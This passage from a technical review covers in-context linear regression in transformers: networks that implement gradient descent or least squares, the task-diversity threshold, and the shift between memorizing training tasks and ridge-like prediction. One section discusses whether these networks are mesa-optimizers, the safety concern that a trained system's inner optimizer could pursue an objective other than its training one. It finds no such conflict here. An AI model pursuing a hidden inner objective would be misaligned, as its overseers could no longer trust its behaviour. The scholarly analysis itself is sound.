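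The two proposals overlap, because a network can do most of the computation needed to invert a matrix and still end with a step of gradient descent. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), which extends von Oswald and colleagues' results to sequence prediction, describes a multi-layer network whose layers improve the scaling of the inputs. With enough such layers, one gradient step gives the least-squares solution. Once the transformed inputs satisfy XᵀX = I, the least-squares formula (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy reduces to Xᵀy, which is a single gradient step of size 1 from zero.

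### Algorithms without a textbook name

Training can also produce a method that researchers would be unlikely to propose in advance. Vladymyrov, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) proved in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* that each layer of a linear transformer maintains the weight vector of an implicit linear regression problem and performs a variant of preconditioned gradient descent. They then trained such networks on prompts whose noise level varied from prompt to prompt, so a good predictor has to infer from the examples how much to shrink its estimate.

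The trained networks matched or beat many reasonable baselines. Vladymyrov and colleagues analysed the solution and found momentum, meaning that each step carries over part of the previous one, and a rescaling that depends on the noise level. They describe it as a new algorithm. The proof that it is a form of gradient descent holds for any weights, so that description follows from linear attention rather than from training, as it did for single layers. Training determined which variant of gradient descent the networks run, and that variant has no established name.

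### The same network, different solvers

Networks with the same architecture and training can also learn different methods. Hagiwara tested this on the two-layer network whose layer normalization can divide by the variance V of the inputs. He trained it ten times on prompts with 50 examples, using the weight penalty and least-squares target mentioned earlier. Each run had new data and new initial weights.

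If a network uses the closed-form route, the standard deviation by which its second layer normalizes the new input's token should be proportional to V. Hagiwara therefore calculated the correlation between the reciprocal of this standard deviation and 1/V over 1,000 test prompts. It was above 0.9 in two of the ten runs and ranged from about 0 to 0.73 in the others. When he repeated the experiment with the new input's token masked, the correlation was again above 0.9 in two of ten runs. The table shows four runs from each experiment.

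| Experiment | Run | Squared error against least squares | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 4 (most accurate) | 0.00063 | 0.51 |
| No mask | 1 | 0.00072 | 0.91 |
| No mask | 8 | 0.00074 | 0.10 |
| No mask | 9 | 0.00105 | 0.93 |
| Mask | 1 (most accurate) | 0.000058 | 0.97 |
| Mask | 10 | 0.000090 | 0.46 |
| Mask | 6 | 0.000095 | 0.35 |
| Mask | 5 | 0.000109 | 0.99 |

Accuracy is almost no guide to which algorithm a network runs. Without the mask, the most accurate network seems to use some other solver, which Hagiwara could not identify. With the mask, the most accurate network uses division, but two networks with low correlations are more accurate than the network with the highest correlation.

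The reason is probably that V varies little in the data. With 50 inputs from N(0, 1), V is usually between 0.8 and 1.2, and a polynomial in V that approximates 1/V over this range does nearly as well as exact division. Hagiwara's comparison with gradient descent supports this. Four steps with the best of five step sizes gave an error of 0.000061, almost the same as the best masked network's 0.000058. Prompts with very large or very small V would separate the methods, but he didn't train or test on them.

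He regressed the best masked network's output on the terms that a least-squares fit might use. The output was almost exactly ȳ + (C/V)(x_q − x̄), as the formula requires. The network used the predicted division but arranged the rest of the computation differently from the hand-built construction. The token for the new input supplied the slope, while the other 50 tokens supplied most of the intercept.

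### Do these networks contain learned optimizers?

Von Oswald and colleagues describe their trained networks as mesa-optimizers. The term comes from a 2019 AI safety paper by Hubinger and colleagues and means a trained system that itself runs an optimization process. Safety researchers care about such systems because the inner process could optimize for a different objective from the one used in training.

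*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* develops the idea for models that predict each next element of a sequence. At every position, the earlier elements form a small regression problem, and the inner objective is a linear model's error on that problem. The paper proves that one layer of linear attention can take a gradient step on all these problems in parallel.

The description is accurate in a narrow sense for a single trained layer of linear attention, which performs a step that lowers the squared error on the examples. But the layer takes a fixed number of steps, with a step size stored in its weights, and doesn't compute the loss or use a stopping rule. The inner objective is the training objective applied to the prompt, so these experiments don't show a conflict between the two.

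Whether a network counts as a mesa-optimizer also depends on its algorithm. Hagiwara's networks that divide by V output the minimizer of the same squared error without searching for it, so knowing that a network's predictions minimize squared error isn't enough to tell whether it contains an optimizer. Deeper models with softmax match gradient descent only partially, so calling them mesa-optimizers goes beyond the evidence.

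### Iterative refinement or one named algorithm?

The layerwise results support iterative refinement. Predictions read from successive layers get steadily closer to least squares, deeper models get closer than shallow ones, and the moment vector can be read out at an earlier layer than the weight vector. For linear attention with one layer or shared weights, the evidence also supports a specific algorithm, because the trained weights match those that implement it.

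Ordinary deeper transformers may not run any textbook algorithm. Starting from zero, gradient descent, GD++ and Newton's iteration all estimate w as a polynomial in XᵀX multiplied by Xᵀy, with different degrees and coefficients. In a network of limited depth, training adjusts the coefficients to lower the loss on the training prompts, and nothing pushes them towards the values a named method would use. Layer normalization also allows layers to divide, so the estimate need not have this polynomial form.

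## What happens when a model is trained on a limited number of tasks?

Raventós and colleagues found that a transformer trained on a short list of regression tasks memorizes the list and does badly on any other task. They also found that with a list of tens of thousands of tasks, it predicts almost like ridge regression on new tasks too, even though memorizing the list would still give a lower training loss. Most of the models in the previous sections were trained with a new w in every prompt, so their training tasks covered the whole normal prior. With a finite list, the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training tasks differs from the one for the prior they were drawn from.

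### The memorizing predictor

Suppose that every training prompt uses one of M weight vectors w₁, …, w_M, all equally likely. Because the prior is equal for all of them, the posterior probability of each task depends only on how well it fits the examples. The posterior mean of w is then

ŵ = Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ, with pⱼ = exp(−Eⱼ/2σ²) / Σₗ exp(−Eₗ/2σ²),

where Eⱼ = Σᵢ(yᵢ − wⱼ·xᵢ)² is the sum of the squared errors that task j makes on the examples. This is the memorizing predictor. The regression papers call it dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error. The pⱼ are a softmax of the scores −Eⱼ/2σ², so with σ² = 0.25 a task loses a factor of e in weight for every extra 0.5 of squared error.

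Take the running example again, with the pairs (1, 1.2) and (2, 1.8) and σ² = 0.25, and suppose that the training list contains only the tasks 0.5, 1 and −1:

| Training task | Squared error on the two pairs | exp(−E/0.5) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.891 |
| −1 | 19.28 | about 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.000 |

The estimate is 0.109 × 0.5 + 0.891 × 1 = 0.945, compared with 0.914 for ridge regression. These values are too close to distinguish the two predictors using this prompt.

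Ridge regression and the memorizing predictor give different estimates when the true task is not on the list of training tasks. If w = 2 and the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), ridge regression estimates w as 10/5.25 = 1.90. The memorizing predictor gives 1.00, because 1 is the closest task on its list. More examples widen the gap, since ridge regression approaches 2 while the memorizing predictor puts more and more weight on 1. The two also differ before the first example, when ridge regression estimates w as 0 and the memorizing predictor uses the average of its list, 0.17.

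### Training on a list

Raventós and colleagues drew M weight vectors once from N(0, I) and kept them throughout training. For each training prompt, they picked one of these vectors at random and combined it with new inputs and new noise. In their standard case with d = 8, the model trained for 500,000 steps on 256 prompts each, or 128 million prompts. Each task therefore came up about two million times with M = 64, and about 3,900 times with M = 2¹⁵ = 32,768.

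They tested every model on new prompts for its training tasks and on prompts for new tasks drawn from N(0, I). The memorizing predictor has the lowest possible error on the training tasks, and ridge regression has the lowest possible error on the new ones. They also measured the average squared difference between each model's predictions and those of each of these two predictors.

With up to about 2⁶ = 64 training tasks, the model's loss closely follows that of the memorizing predictor. The model does very well on the training tasks but much worse than ridge regression on new ones. With more training tasks, its loss gradually approaches that of ridge regression on both training and new tasks. It then does better than the memorizing predictor on new tasks and worse on the training tasks.

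Some of this drift has to happen, since a long enough list of tasks is nearly the same as the full prior, but these lists are far too short to approximate it. With 32,768 tasks in eight dimensions, the squared distance from a new task to the nearest one on the list averages about 0.9, so a predictor that picks the nearest task has an expected squared error of about 0.9 on top of the noise. After 15 examples, ridge regression's error is only about 0.3 on top of the noise.

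Predicting like ridge regression also gives the model a much higher error on its training tasks than the memorizing predictor has. Fifteen examples are usually enough to identify which of the 32,768 tasks produced them, so the memorizing predictor's error is then close to the noise variance of 0.25, whereas that of ridge regression is about 0.55. Training on squared error pushes the model towards the lower error, but the model does not reach it.

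### The threshold

Raventós and colleagues tested whether more training prompts for the same M tasks always bring a model closer to the memorizing predictor. They raised the number of prompts per step from 256 to 512 and then to 1,024, keeping the number of steps the same.

The expectation held for short lists of tasks. With up to 2¹⁰ tasks, the extra prompts moved the model's predictions on the training tasks towards the memorizing predictor, and between 2¹⁰ and 2¹⁴ tasks they moved its predictions away from ridge regression. The direction reversed somewhere between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks. Above that, more prompts from the same fixed list made the model more like ridge regression on both new and training tasks, even though this left its training loss higher than it could have been.

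The task-diversity threshold is the value of M at which this reversal happens. It is far above 64 tasks, where the model's loss starts to differ from the memorizing predictor's. A model trained on 1,000 tasks does better on new tasks than the memorizing predictor. But further training makes it more like that predictor, so part of its success on new tasks comes from not having finished learning its training tasks.

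Raventós and colleagues infer from the reversal that a sharp transition separates memorizing from ridge regression in the limit of unlimited prompts per task. They are extrapolating from three batch sizes and a few longer runs.

### Is the model just undertrained?

Doubling the number of steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold, which addresses the objection that a model with 2¹⁵ tasks would also memorize them if trained for longer. The model's behaviour seems to depend on the total number of prompts. Training for 250,000 steps with 512 prompts per step, 500,000 with 256 and a million with 128 all led to the same behaviour at each M.

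In a stronger test, Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 4 layers and 64 entries per token, for two million steps. Its threshold stayed between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, even with eight times as many prompts as in its shortest runs. Below the threshold, the distance to ridge regression typically fell at first and then rose as the model specialized. The turning point came later with more tasks, at a step roughly proportional to M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so doubling M delayed it by a factor of about 1.4. This rule broke down above 2¹⁰ tasks, where the distance kept falling until the end of training.

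This is reasonable evidence against simple undertraining, but no finite run can rule it out. The learning rate also fell to zero at the end of every run, which alone would stop a slow return to memorizing. Later work disagrees on whether longer training reverses the result, and the next section covers that question and the reasons for the switch. The basic effect is not disputed, and *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reproduced it for regression and two other kinds of task.

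### Other explanations for good predictions on new tasks

A model that could not store the task list precisely might behave like a memorizing predictor with a blurred memory. Raventós and colleagues built such a predictor by replacing each task in the prior with a normal distribution of variance ε² centred on it. For each task on the list, the predictor computes a ridge estimate that shrinks towards that task instead of towards zero. It then averages the M estimates, weighted by how well they explain the examples. The researchers chose the ε² that worked best on new tasks, an advantage the transformer did not have, but the transformer still did better when trained on 2¹³ or more tasks. So blurred memory alone doesn't explain its success on new tasks, at least if the blur is the same in all directions and for all tasks.

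They also tested tasks on a path between two training tasks wᵢ and wⱼ, given by αwᵢ + (1 − α)wⱼ with α from 0 to 1 and rescaled to the average length of the two. The middle of the path is usually far from every training task. A model trained on 2⁵ tasks did as badly there as the memorizing predictor. With 2¹⁰ tasks, it did better than the memorizing predictor but worse than ridge regression, and with 2¹⁵ it matched ridge regression along the whole path. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) repeated the comparison for outputs without noise, where the memorizing predictor picks the training task with the smallest squared error. Transformers did about as well as this predictor when trained on few tasks and better when trained on many.

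It is also possible that transformers use something like ridge regression whatever tasks they are trained on. To check this, Raventós and colleagues drew the entries of each w from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails than a normal distribution. Ridge regression is not optimal for these tasks. The optimal predictor has no simple formula, so they compared their models against a transformer trained on a new Laplace task in every prompt. The threshold again lay between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵, and above it more data lowered the loss on new tasks. This supports the view that models learn the distribution from which the list of tasks was drawn. But they compared losses rather than predictions, and their reference was another transformer, so the evidence is weaker than for the normal prior.

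The trained weights also suggest that a long finite list of tasks leads training to the same region of weight space as a new task in every prompt. Raventós and colleagues paired small models trained on finite lists with small models trained on unlimited tasks, and averaged the weights of each pair. From about 2¹³ tasks on, the averaged model had almost the same training loss as the two original models. With fewer tasks, its loss was much higher. The models trained on long lists were also closer in weight space to those trained on unlimited tasks.

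### What moves the threshold

The threshold is not a constant of nature. It depends on the problem, the network and the training method:

| Change | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Standard model, d = 8 | between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ |
| Laplace prior | between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ |
| Small model, d = 8 | between 2¹¹ and 2¹² |
| 12-layer model, d = 8, 16 and 32 | about 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ |
| More weight decay, standard model | lower |
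| Wider token vectors, standard model | unchanged |
| Wider token vectors or more layers, small model | higher |

In the dimension experiment, Raventós and colleagues used prompts of up to 2d examples and raised the noise variance in proportion to d. They tested only three values of d, but across these the threshold grew in proportion to d, at about 2,000 tasks per dimension. With 2²⁰ tasks, the transformer stayed about equally close to ridge regression at every d, whereas the memorizing predictor moved further from it as d grew. The squared distance from a new task to the nearest of M training tasks shrinks roughly as M^(−2/d), so halving it takes 16 times as many tasks when d = 8 and 65,536 times as many when d = 32.

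Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, consistently lowered the threshold as its strength rose over three orders of magnitude, so models generalized from fewer tasks. It also made predictions above the threshold less accurate. Raventós and colleagues suggest that training has some implicit regularization, which would push a model towards ridge regression even without an explicit penalty.

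The effect of model size suggests that memory capacity matters. The standard model has about eight times as many weights as the small one (1.6 million versus 0.2 million), and its threshold is also about eight times as high. A larger network can store more tasks, so it must be trained on more of them before it stops memorizing. However, widening the standard model's token vectors adds weights without moving the threshold. Raventós and colleagues think that capacity limits only the small model, but they did not test this directly.

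### A solvable model with linear attention

Theorists can calculate the effect of a finite list of training tasks exactly for a single layer of linear attention, because its prediction is linear in the entries of one matrix. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) treats training as one large regression problem whose d² unknowns are those entries. As the input dimension d grows, the number of examples per prompt and the number of training tasks M grow in proportion to d, and the number of training prompts grows in proportion to d². The paper measures memorization as the layer's error on new tasks minus its error on the training tasks. This difference is zero for ridge regression, which does not use the list of training tasks.

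When both the prompts and the training set are very long and the outputs have no noise, the gap is

1 − M/d for M < d, and 0 for M > d,

in units where always predicting 0 gives an error of 1. Noise multiplies the first expression by a constant. The transition therefore sits at exactly one task per dimension.

Without noise, the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ over a long prompt is proportional to w, so the layer only has to learn a matrix that turns this sum into w. If M is less than d, the training tasks span only M of the d directions. The layer learns the right answer in those directions, and with a small penalty on the weights, its matrix is zero in all the others. On average, a fraction 1 − M/d of a new task's squared length lies in the directions the layer hasn't learned, which is half for a layer trained on 10 tasks in 20 dimensions.

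A linear attention layer can't memorize individual tasks as a full transformer can, because it has no way to compute the weights pⱼ in the memorizing predictor. Its loss is quadratic in w, so with unlimited prompts the list of training tasks affects the estimate BXᵀy only through the average of the matrices wⱼwⱼᵀ. In effect, the layer learns which directions tasks lie in and how much they vary there. *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention* (Letey, 2025) calls linear attention "an extremely efficient task generalizer", but it is equally accurate to say that the architecture can't memorize individual tasks.

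With prompts of ordinary length, the gap shrinks in proportion to d/M rather than vanishing at M = d. For the memorizing predictor, it shrinks so slowly that the number of tasks has to grow exponentially with d to make it small. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their derivation are heuristic, but their formulas agree well with simulations in about 100 dimensions.

They also trained transformers with softmax attention and feed-forward layers, for d = 20, 40 and 80. The gaps for the three dimensions fell on roughly the same curve when plotted against M/d. They approached zero at fewer than one task per dimension, which seems hard to reconcile with the 2,000 tasks per dimension that Raventós and colleagues found.

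The two numbers measure different things, though. Lu and colleagues ask when a trained model does about equally well on new tasks and training tasks, while Raventós and colleagues ask when more data stops making a model memorize. Lu and colleagues also trained on far fewer prompts, using 10d² (64,000 for d = 80) and going over them repeatedly. Raventós and colleagues used 128 million new prompts, and a model trained on 64 tasks in eight dimensions still matched the memorizing predictor. A small gap between errors on new and training tasks also doesn't show that a model predicts accurately, because a model that always predicts 0 has nearly the same error on both when the list of training tasks is long.

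Lu and colleagues train on a fixed set of prompts. In their theory, the error peaks when the number of prompts is close to d², the number of weights, and falls again as more prompts are added. This peak depends on the set being fixed, so it can't appear in the other experiments. They don't expect it in models that see new prompts throughout training, as large language models mostly do.

*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) extends this kind of calculation to outputs that depend on x through a single direction. It compares a kernel learner, which uses fixed features, with one that learns its features. With d = 24 and 1.2 million prompts, raising the number of tasks from 24 to 192 narrowed the error gap between training tasks and new tasks for both. The kernel learner's error on its training tasks rose, as it did for the transformers of Raventós and colleagues, while the feature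 learner mainly improved on new tasks.

### How many tasks does pretraining need?

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, proved a bound for one layer of linear attention, written as a single gradient step with a trained d × d matrix. Each of the M tasks supplies one prompt, which training uses once. The layer's error exceeds that of the best possible layer by a term that shrinks quickly with training, plus a term proportional to

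D log M / M,

where D, the effective dimension, counts the entries of the matrix that the training data can noticeably influence.

In the worst case, such as when the inputs vary equally in all directions, D is d². With d = 100, an excess error of 0.01 would then take about a million tasks, ignoring constants and logarithms. But D can be much smaller. If the variance of the inputs halves from each direction to the next, the bound depends on the prompt length and M but not on d. Wu and colleagues' claim that a "dimension-independent number" of tasks is enough holds for inputs like these, but not for the equally spread inputs in most of the experiments.

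When each prompt has its own task, the number of tasks equals the number of prompts, so a count of d² tasks does not contradict the transition at M = d. Lu and colleagues vary the two separately and find that the layer needs about d tasks and d² prompts. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, also give every training prompt its own task, and they solve the training dynamics of a linear attention layer exactly. The layer has d(d + 1) weights that affect its prediction, or about d². With fewer prompts than weights and no weight decay, some combinations of these weights receive no gradient and keep their starting values however long training lasts.

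Wu and colleagues also compared the best layer with optimally tuned ridge regression. The layer's error is within a constant factor of the Bayes-optimal error when the signal is not much stronger than the noise and test prompts are about as long as training prompts. The layer can do worse when test prompts are much shorter. For example, its excess error is about twice that of ridge regression when the training prompts are four times as long as the test prompts and the input variance in the i-th direction is proportional to 1/i².

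They present their bound as a theoretical justification for the results of Raventós and colleagues, among others. The bound explains why a limited number of tasks can be enough. It does not explain the more surprising finding, that a network makes ridge-like predictions even when the same tasks recur thousands of times and memorizing them would lower its training loss. In their set-up no task recurs, and a single layer could not memorize the list of tasks even if they did.

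### What "non-Bayesian" means

In the title of the paper by Raventós and colleagues, "non-Bayesian" means non-Bayesian with respect to the list of M training tasks. Above the threshold, the model's predictions are still close to those of a Bayesian whose prior also allows tasks that are not on the list.

The finding refutes a simple version of the Bayesian account, in which a model's prior is the distribution of its training tasks. Raventós and colleagues had this version in mind, and they confirm it for short lists of tasks. For long lists, a defender of the Bayesian account can reply that the model has a wider prior. A statistician who saw 32,768 tasks drawn from an unknown distribution, and expected new ones, would also infer a distribution close to N(0, I).

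The training loss doesn't measure predictions on new tasks, so it can't be the reason a model uses a prior wider than the list of training tasks. The wider prior has to come from the architecture, the limits on the network's size or the training process. The Bayesian account therefore can't predict what a model will do from the training data alone. It also needs a rule for when the model uses the list as its prior and when it uses the distribution those tasks were drawn from.

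## Why do models switch between memorizing and ridge-like prediction?

The best-supported explanation is a trade-off between accuracy and complexity that shifts during training. A network that predicts like ridge regression can be fairly simple because it doesn't need to store any tasks. Storing the task list lowers the training loss but requires more complicated weights. If training favours simple solutions early on and accurate ones later, a model should start ridge-like and then specialize to its training tasks. Models trained on lists of intermediate length do this, and researchers call it transient generalization.

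### Ridge first, then the task list

Panwar and colleagues noticed the effect in a short experiment. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied it in detail in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on lists of 1 to 32,768 tasks, with d = 8, up to 16 examples and σ² = 0.125. Each longer list contained all the shorter ones, so every model was trained on the first task. This let the researchers compare all the models on prompts from that task.

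In models trained on 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose to that of the memorizing predictor. The rise began after about 2,600 training steps with 16 tasks, 9,200 with 64 and 14,700 with 128. With 362 or more tasks, the models became ridge-like and stayed that way until training ended at 150,000 steps. Models trained on 182 and 256 tasks ended between the two.

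To track how each model changed during training, Carroll and colleagues saved about 2,200 checkpoints per training run and recorded each checkpoint's predictions on the same 512 prompts. With 16 predictions per prompt, each checkpoint is a point with 8,192 coordinates, and each training run is a path through that space. They then applied principal component analysis to all the paths together to find the directions in which the points vary most.

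One of the top two directions matched the difference between ridge regression and the memorizing predictor, although neither predictor was used in the analysis. Models with short lists moved straight to the memorizing predictor. The longer the list, the more the paths bent towards ridge regression before turning away, and with the longest lists they ended at ridge regression. The bend comes mostly from predictions made after two to four examples, where the two predictors differ most.

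These pictures need some caution because the two directions capture only 27.5 per cent of the variation, and even random walks produce smooth curves with turning points when plotted this way. Carroll and colleagues trust the bends because the error on new tasks changes direction at the same steps, so the error curves are the main evidence.

### Measuring the complexity of a solution

Carroll and colleagues take their explanation from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weight settings give the same predictions. It describes a Bayesian learner that holds a posterior over the network's weights. Let N be the number of training prompts, ℓ the average loss of a solution and λ its complexity. Ignoring smaller terms, the log-odds of ridge-like weights over memorizing weights are

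(λ_mem − λ_ridge) log N − (ℓ_ridge − ℓ_mem) N.

The complexity term grows only with log N, while the loss term grows in proportion to N. If memorizing is more complex but more accurate, the learner starts with ridge regression and must eventually switch to memorizing. For example, with a complexity gap of 20 and a loss gap of 0.01, the switch comes after about 19,800 prompts. A longer list narrows the loss gap, because the memorizing predictor approaches ridge regression. Halving the loss gap to 0.005 delays the switch to about 42,600 prompts, even if the complexity gap stays the same.

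The complexity λ is the local learning coefficient, which works like a count of the parameters a solution uses. To estimate it, Carroll and colleagues took small, noisy training steps from the trained weights, with a weak pull back to the start, and measured how much the loss rose on average. The coefficient is low if the weights can move in many directions without raising the loss much.

The estimates mostly fit the explanation. Among models that ended up memorizing, the coefficient rose with the number of tasks and passed the ridge-like models' coefficient at about the number where transient generalization begins. But with more than 32 tasks it stopped rising, which Carroll and colleagues did not expect. They suggest that these models only partly approximate the memorizing predictor.

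The estimates also don't cover the most important case, the longest lists, because no model memorizes them and so there are no memorizing weights to measure. The claim that memorizing thousands of tasks is much more complex than ridge regression is therefore an extrapolation. The theory also concerns Bayesian learning, while the networks are trained by gradient descent. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a similar, still unknown principle may apply to gradient descent, but they say it is unclear how far it governs the training of networks.

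### A formula for the switch

Wurgaft and colleagues leave the weights out altogether and model only the predictions. They treat a trained network's output as a mixture of the two predictors:

prediction = p × memorizing + (1 − p) × generalizing, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−η)).

Here η is the log-odds in favour of the memorizing predictor. If the memorizing predictor estimates w as 1.00 and ridge regression as 1.90, a model with p = 0.5 should behave as though w were 1.45. The log-odds depend on the number of training steps N and the number of tasks M:

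η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL(M) − ΔK(M), with ΔK(M) = ln 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β).

- ΔL(M) is the average loss of the generalizing predictor on the training tasks minus that of the memorizing predictor.
- K_mem and K_gen are the complexities of the two predictors, in bits.
- α sets how quickly the value of further training falls off.
- β sets how strongly the network penalizes complexity.
- γ sets the overall scale of the loss term.

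The formula comes from applying Bayes' rule to training, with the two predictors as competing hypotheses. The log-odds after training are the log-odds before training plus the evidence from the training data. To set the starting odds, Wurgaft and colleagues give a predictor of complexity K a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K^β), which favors simpler predictors. K should be the length of the shortest program that computes the predictor, but that length can't be calculated. They approximate it by compressing the predictor's code, along with any data it needs, using four compression programs and taking the smallest result. Ridge regression needs only a few lines of code, while the memorizing predictor has to include its list, so K_mem grows with M.

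An ideal Bayesian learner would use all the evidence in every prompt. But a neural network's loss usually falls as a power of the amount of training, with diminishing returns, so Wurgaft and colleagues count N steps as only γN^(1−α) steps' worth of evidence. Their derivation is loose here because it divides by the predictor's loss, which differs between the two predictors and between lists, and then treats the result as a single constant γ.

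As a made-up example, let α = 0.5, γΔL = 0.1 and ΔK = 10, so that η = 0.1√N − 10. After 2,500 steps, η is −5 and the model is over 99 per cent ridge-like. After 10,000 steps the two predictors have equal weight, and after 22,500 steps the model is over 99 per cent memorizing. If doubling the length of the list raised ΔK to 15 and lowered γΔL to 0.08, the crossover would move from 10,000 steps to about 35,000.

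### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted α, β and γ to the predictions of transformers at many points in training, for lists of 4 to 4,096 tasks. They used 80 per cent of the combinations of N and M for fitting and the rest for testing. In linear regression, the formula explained an average of 97 per cent of the variance in the transformers' predictions. The weight p had a correlation of 0.99 with a direct measure of where each transformer lay between the two predictors. An earlier method, which fits a separate weight for every combination of N and M, would have needed more than 900 fitted numbers instead of three.

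However, Wurgaft and colleagues fit the three numbers separately for each combination of dimension, prompt length and network width. The formula also covers only prompts from training tasks, and only after the earliest part of training, so it can't explain the first half of transient generalization, when a network approaches ridge regression. In the formula, the model starts out ridge-like and can only move towards memorizing.

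The R² is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the two predictors give similar answers on long prompts, where any mixture of them fits well. The better evidence is that removing α, β or γ made the formula clearly worse in each case.

The formula's predictions about training are a more demanding test. Wurgaft and colleagues tested them mainly in a simpler setting than regression, in which each task is an urn with its own proportions of eight types of ball, and the model predicts the next ball from those already drawn:

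| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The weight on memorizing follows an S-shaped curve in N^(1−α) | close fit |
| Behaviour changes fastest where the two predictors have equal weight | confirmed |
| The time to specialization grows faster than linearly with M | confirmed, but later than predicted for the longest lists |

The growth in time follows from the formula, because a longer list raises the complexity penalty and shrinks the loss advantage. Setting η to zero gives the crossover at

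N* = [ΔK(M) / (γΔL(M))]^(1/(1−α)).

To see the crossover with 512 urns, Wurgaft and colleagues had to train for up to 10 million steps, a hundred times as long as in their main experiments.

This seems to contradict Raventós and colleagues, who found that the turning point in regression grew sublinearly, as M^0.47. Carroll and colleagues' figures are also sublinear, since eight times as many tasks (128 instead of 16) delayed the turning point by a factor of 5.7. But the turning point is when a model starts to leave ridge regression, while N* is when it has gone halfway to memorizing. Both results could hold if models trained on more tasks change more slowly once they start.

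Wider feed-forward layers also led to more memorizing, and the fitted β fell roughly exponentially with width. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that larger models penalize complexity less.

### Would every model memorize in the end?

If the formula is right, the memorizing predictor has some advantage in training loss on any finite list, so enough training should always lead to memorizing. Raventós and colleagues concluded instead that above the task-diversity threshold, more training only makes a model more ridge-like. Wurgaft and colleagues present their results as refuting that conclusion.

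They disagree partly because they measure different things. Raventós and colleagues measure the distance between a model's predictions and those of ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues take that distance, subtract the distance to the memorizing predictor, and divide by the distance between the two predictors. They rescale the result, called the relative distance, so that 0 means ridge-like and 1 means memorizing. With squared distances, it gives the model's position along the straight line between the two predictors, and any error off that line cancels out.

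A model can therefore get closer to ridge regression and drift towards memorizing at the same time. Suppose a model is a tenth of the way along a line of length 1 from ridge regression to the memorizing predictor, with a squared error of 0.3 off the line. Its squared distance from ridge regression is 0.01 + 0.3 = 0.31. Later it is three-tenths of the way along, but its squared error off the line has fallen to 0.05. Its squared distance is now 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.14, so it is closer to ridge regression, although its relative distance has risen from 0.1 to 0.3. Wurgaft and colleagues found this pattern in regression with 256 and 512 tasks, where the models approached both predictors, but the memorizing one faster.

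That is a good reason not to rely on the distance to ridge regression alone, but it doesn't settle what happens with very long lists. The experiments differ in several ways that affect the answer:

| For d = 8 | Raventós and colleagues, standard model | Carroll and colleagues | Wurgaft and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| Training prompts | 128 million | 154 million | 13 million |
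| Learning rate after warm-up | falls to zero | constant | constant in the main runs |
| Longest finite list | over 32,768 tasks | 32,768 tasks | 4,096 tasks |

Raventós and colleagues also saw models trained on a few thousand tasks move away from ridge regression with more training data. A drift at 256 or 512 tasks is therefore compatible with their claim, which concerns lists of more than about 16,000 tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues extrapolate the drift to such lists, and they acknowledge that specialization might take a very long time.

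Some of their own results count against the extrapolation. With a constant learning rate, the weight on memorizing often levelled off below 1, contrary to the formula. Gradually lowering the rate helped, but not reliably. In regression it worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000, and longer training could bring the plateau back.

Carroll and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after the warm-up, so a falling rate can't explain why their models stayed ridge-like, though it might explain why Raventós and colleagues' models never returned to memorizing. Lack of time doesn't obviously explain it either, because Carroll and colleagues' models near the threshold reached their lowest error on new tasks after about 30,000 steps and had another 120,000 to specialize.

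Carroll and colleagues consider three explanations but reach no firm conclusion. The networks may be too small to store longer lists, may need more training, or may lose the ability to change. The last idea has some support, because the estimated complexity of all the models falls late in training, at roughly the time when models near the threshold would have to specialize. Earlier work on a similar model found that many internal weights shrink to zero during such a fall.

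A model may also memorize some of its tasks and never the rest. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports this for sequences from random processes called Markov chains, where models trained on more than about 256 chains memorized only a subset. Extending the trend suggests that models would memorize none above about 5,000. Memorizing often comes late, so Wurgaft and colleagues are right that a ridge-like model may still be drifting toward it. But nobody has shown a regression model trained on tens of thousands of tasks later memorizing them.

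### Compression and shared circuits

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) explains why training might favour simple solutions. Suppose you compress a dataset by sending one data point at a time. Before each point, a learner fits a model to the earlier points, and sending the next point takes as many bits as that model's log loss on it. A sequence model trained on log loss minimizes exactly this total, called the prequential code length. Since a learner that finds a simple rule predicts well after few points and needs fewer bits, Elmoznino and colleagues conclude that training favours low error and simplicity together.

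Elmoznino and colleagues' argument is about the rule that a network infers from a prompt, such as a weight vector w. It doesn't explain why a network would prefer ridge regression to a stored list of tasks. On the training tasks, the memorizing predictor gives the shortest code for the data, because it learns w from fewer examples. They note that a complete description of the data must also include the learner itself, and the stored list would make the memorizing learner longer to describe. But the training loss doesn't include the length of the learner's description, so something else must cause the preference for ridge regression.

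*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason for the early generalizing phase. In its experiments, a two-layer transformer sees two labelled images and has to label a third from the same class as one of them. Each class always has the same label in training, so the model can either copy the label from the prompt or remember it.

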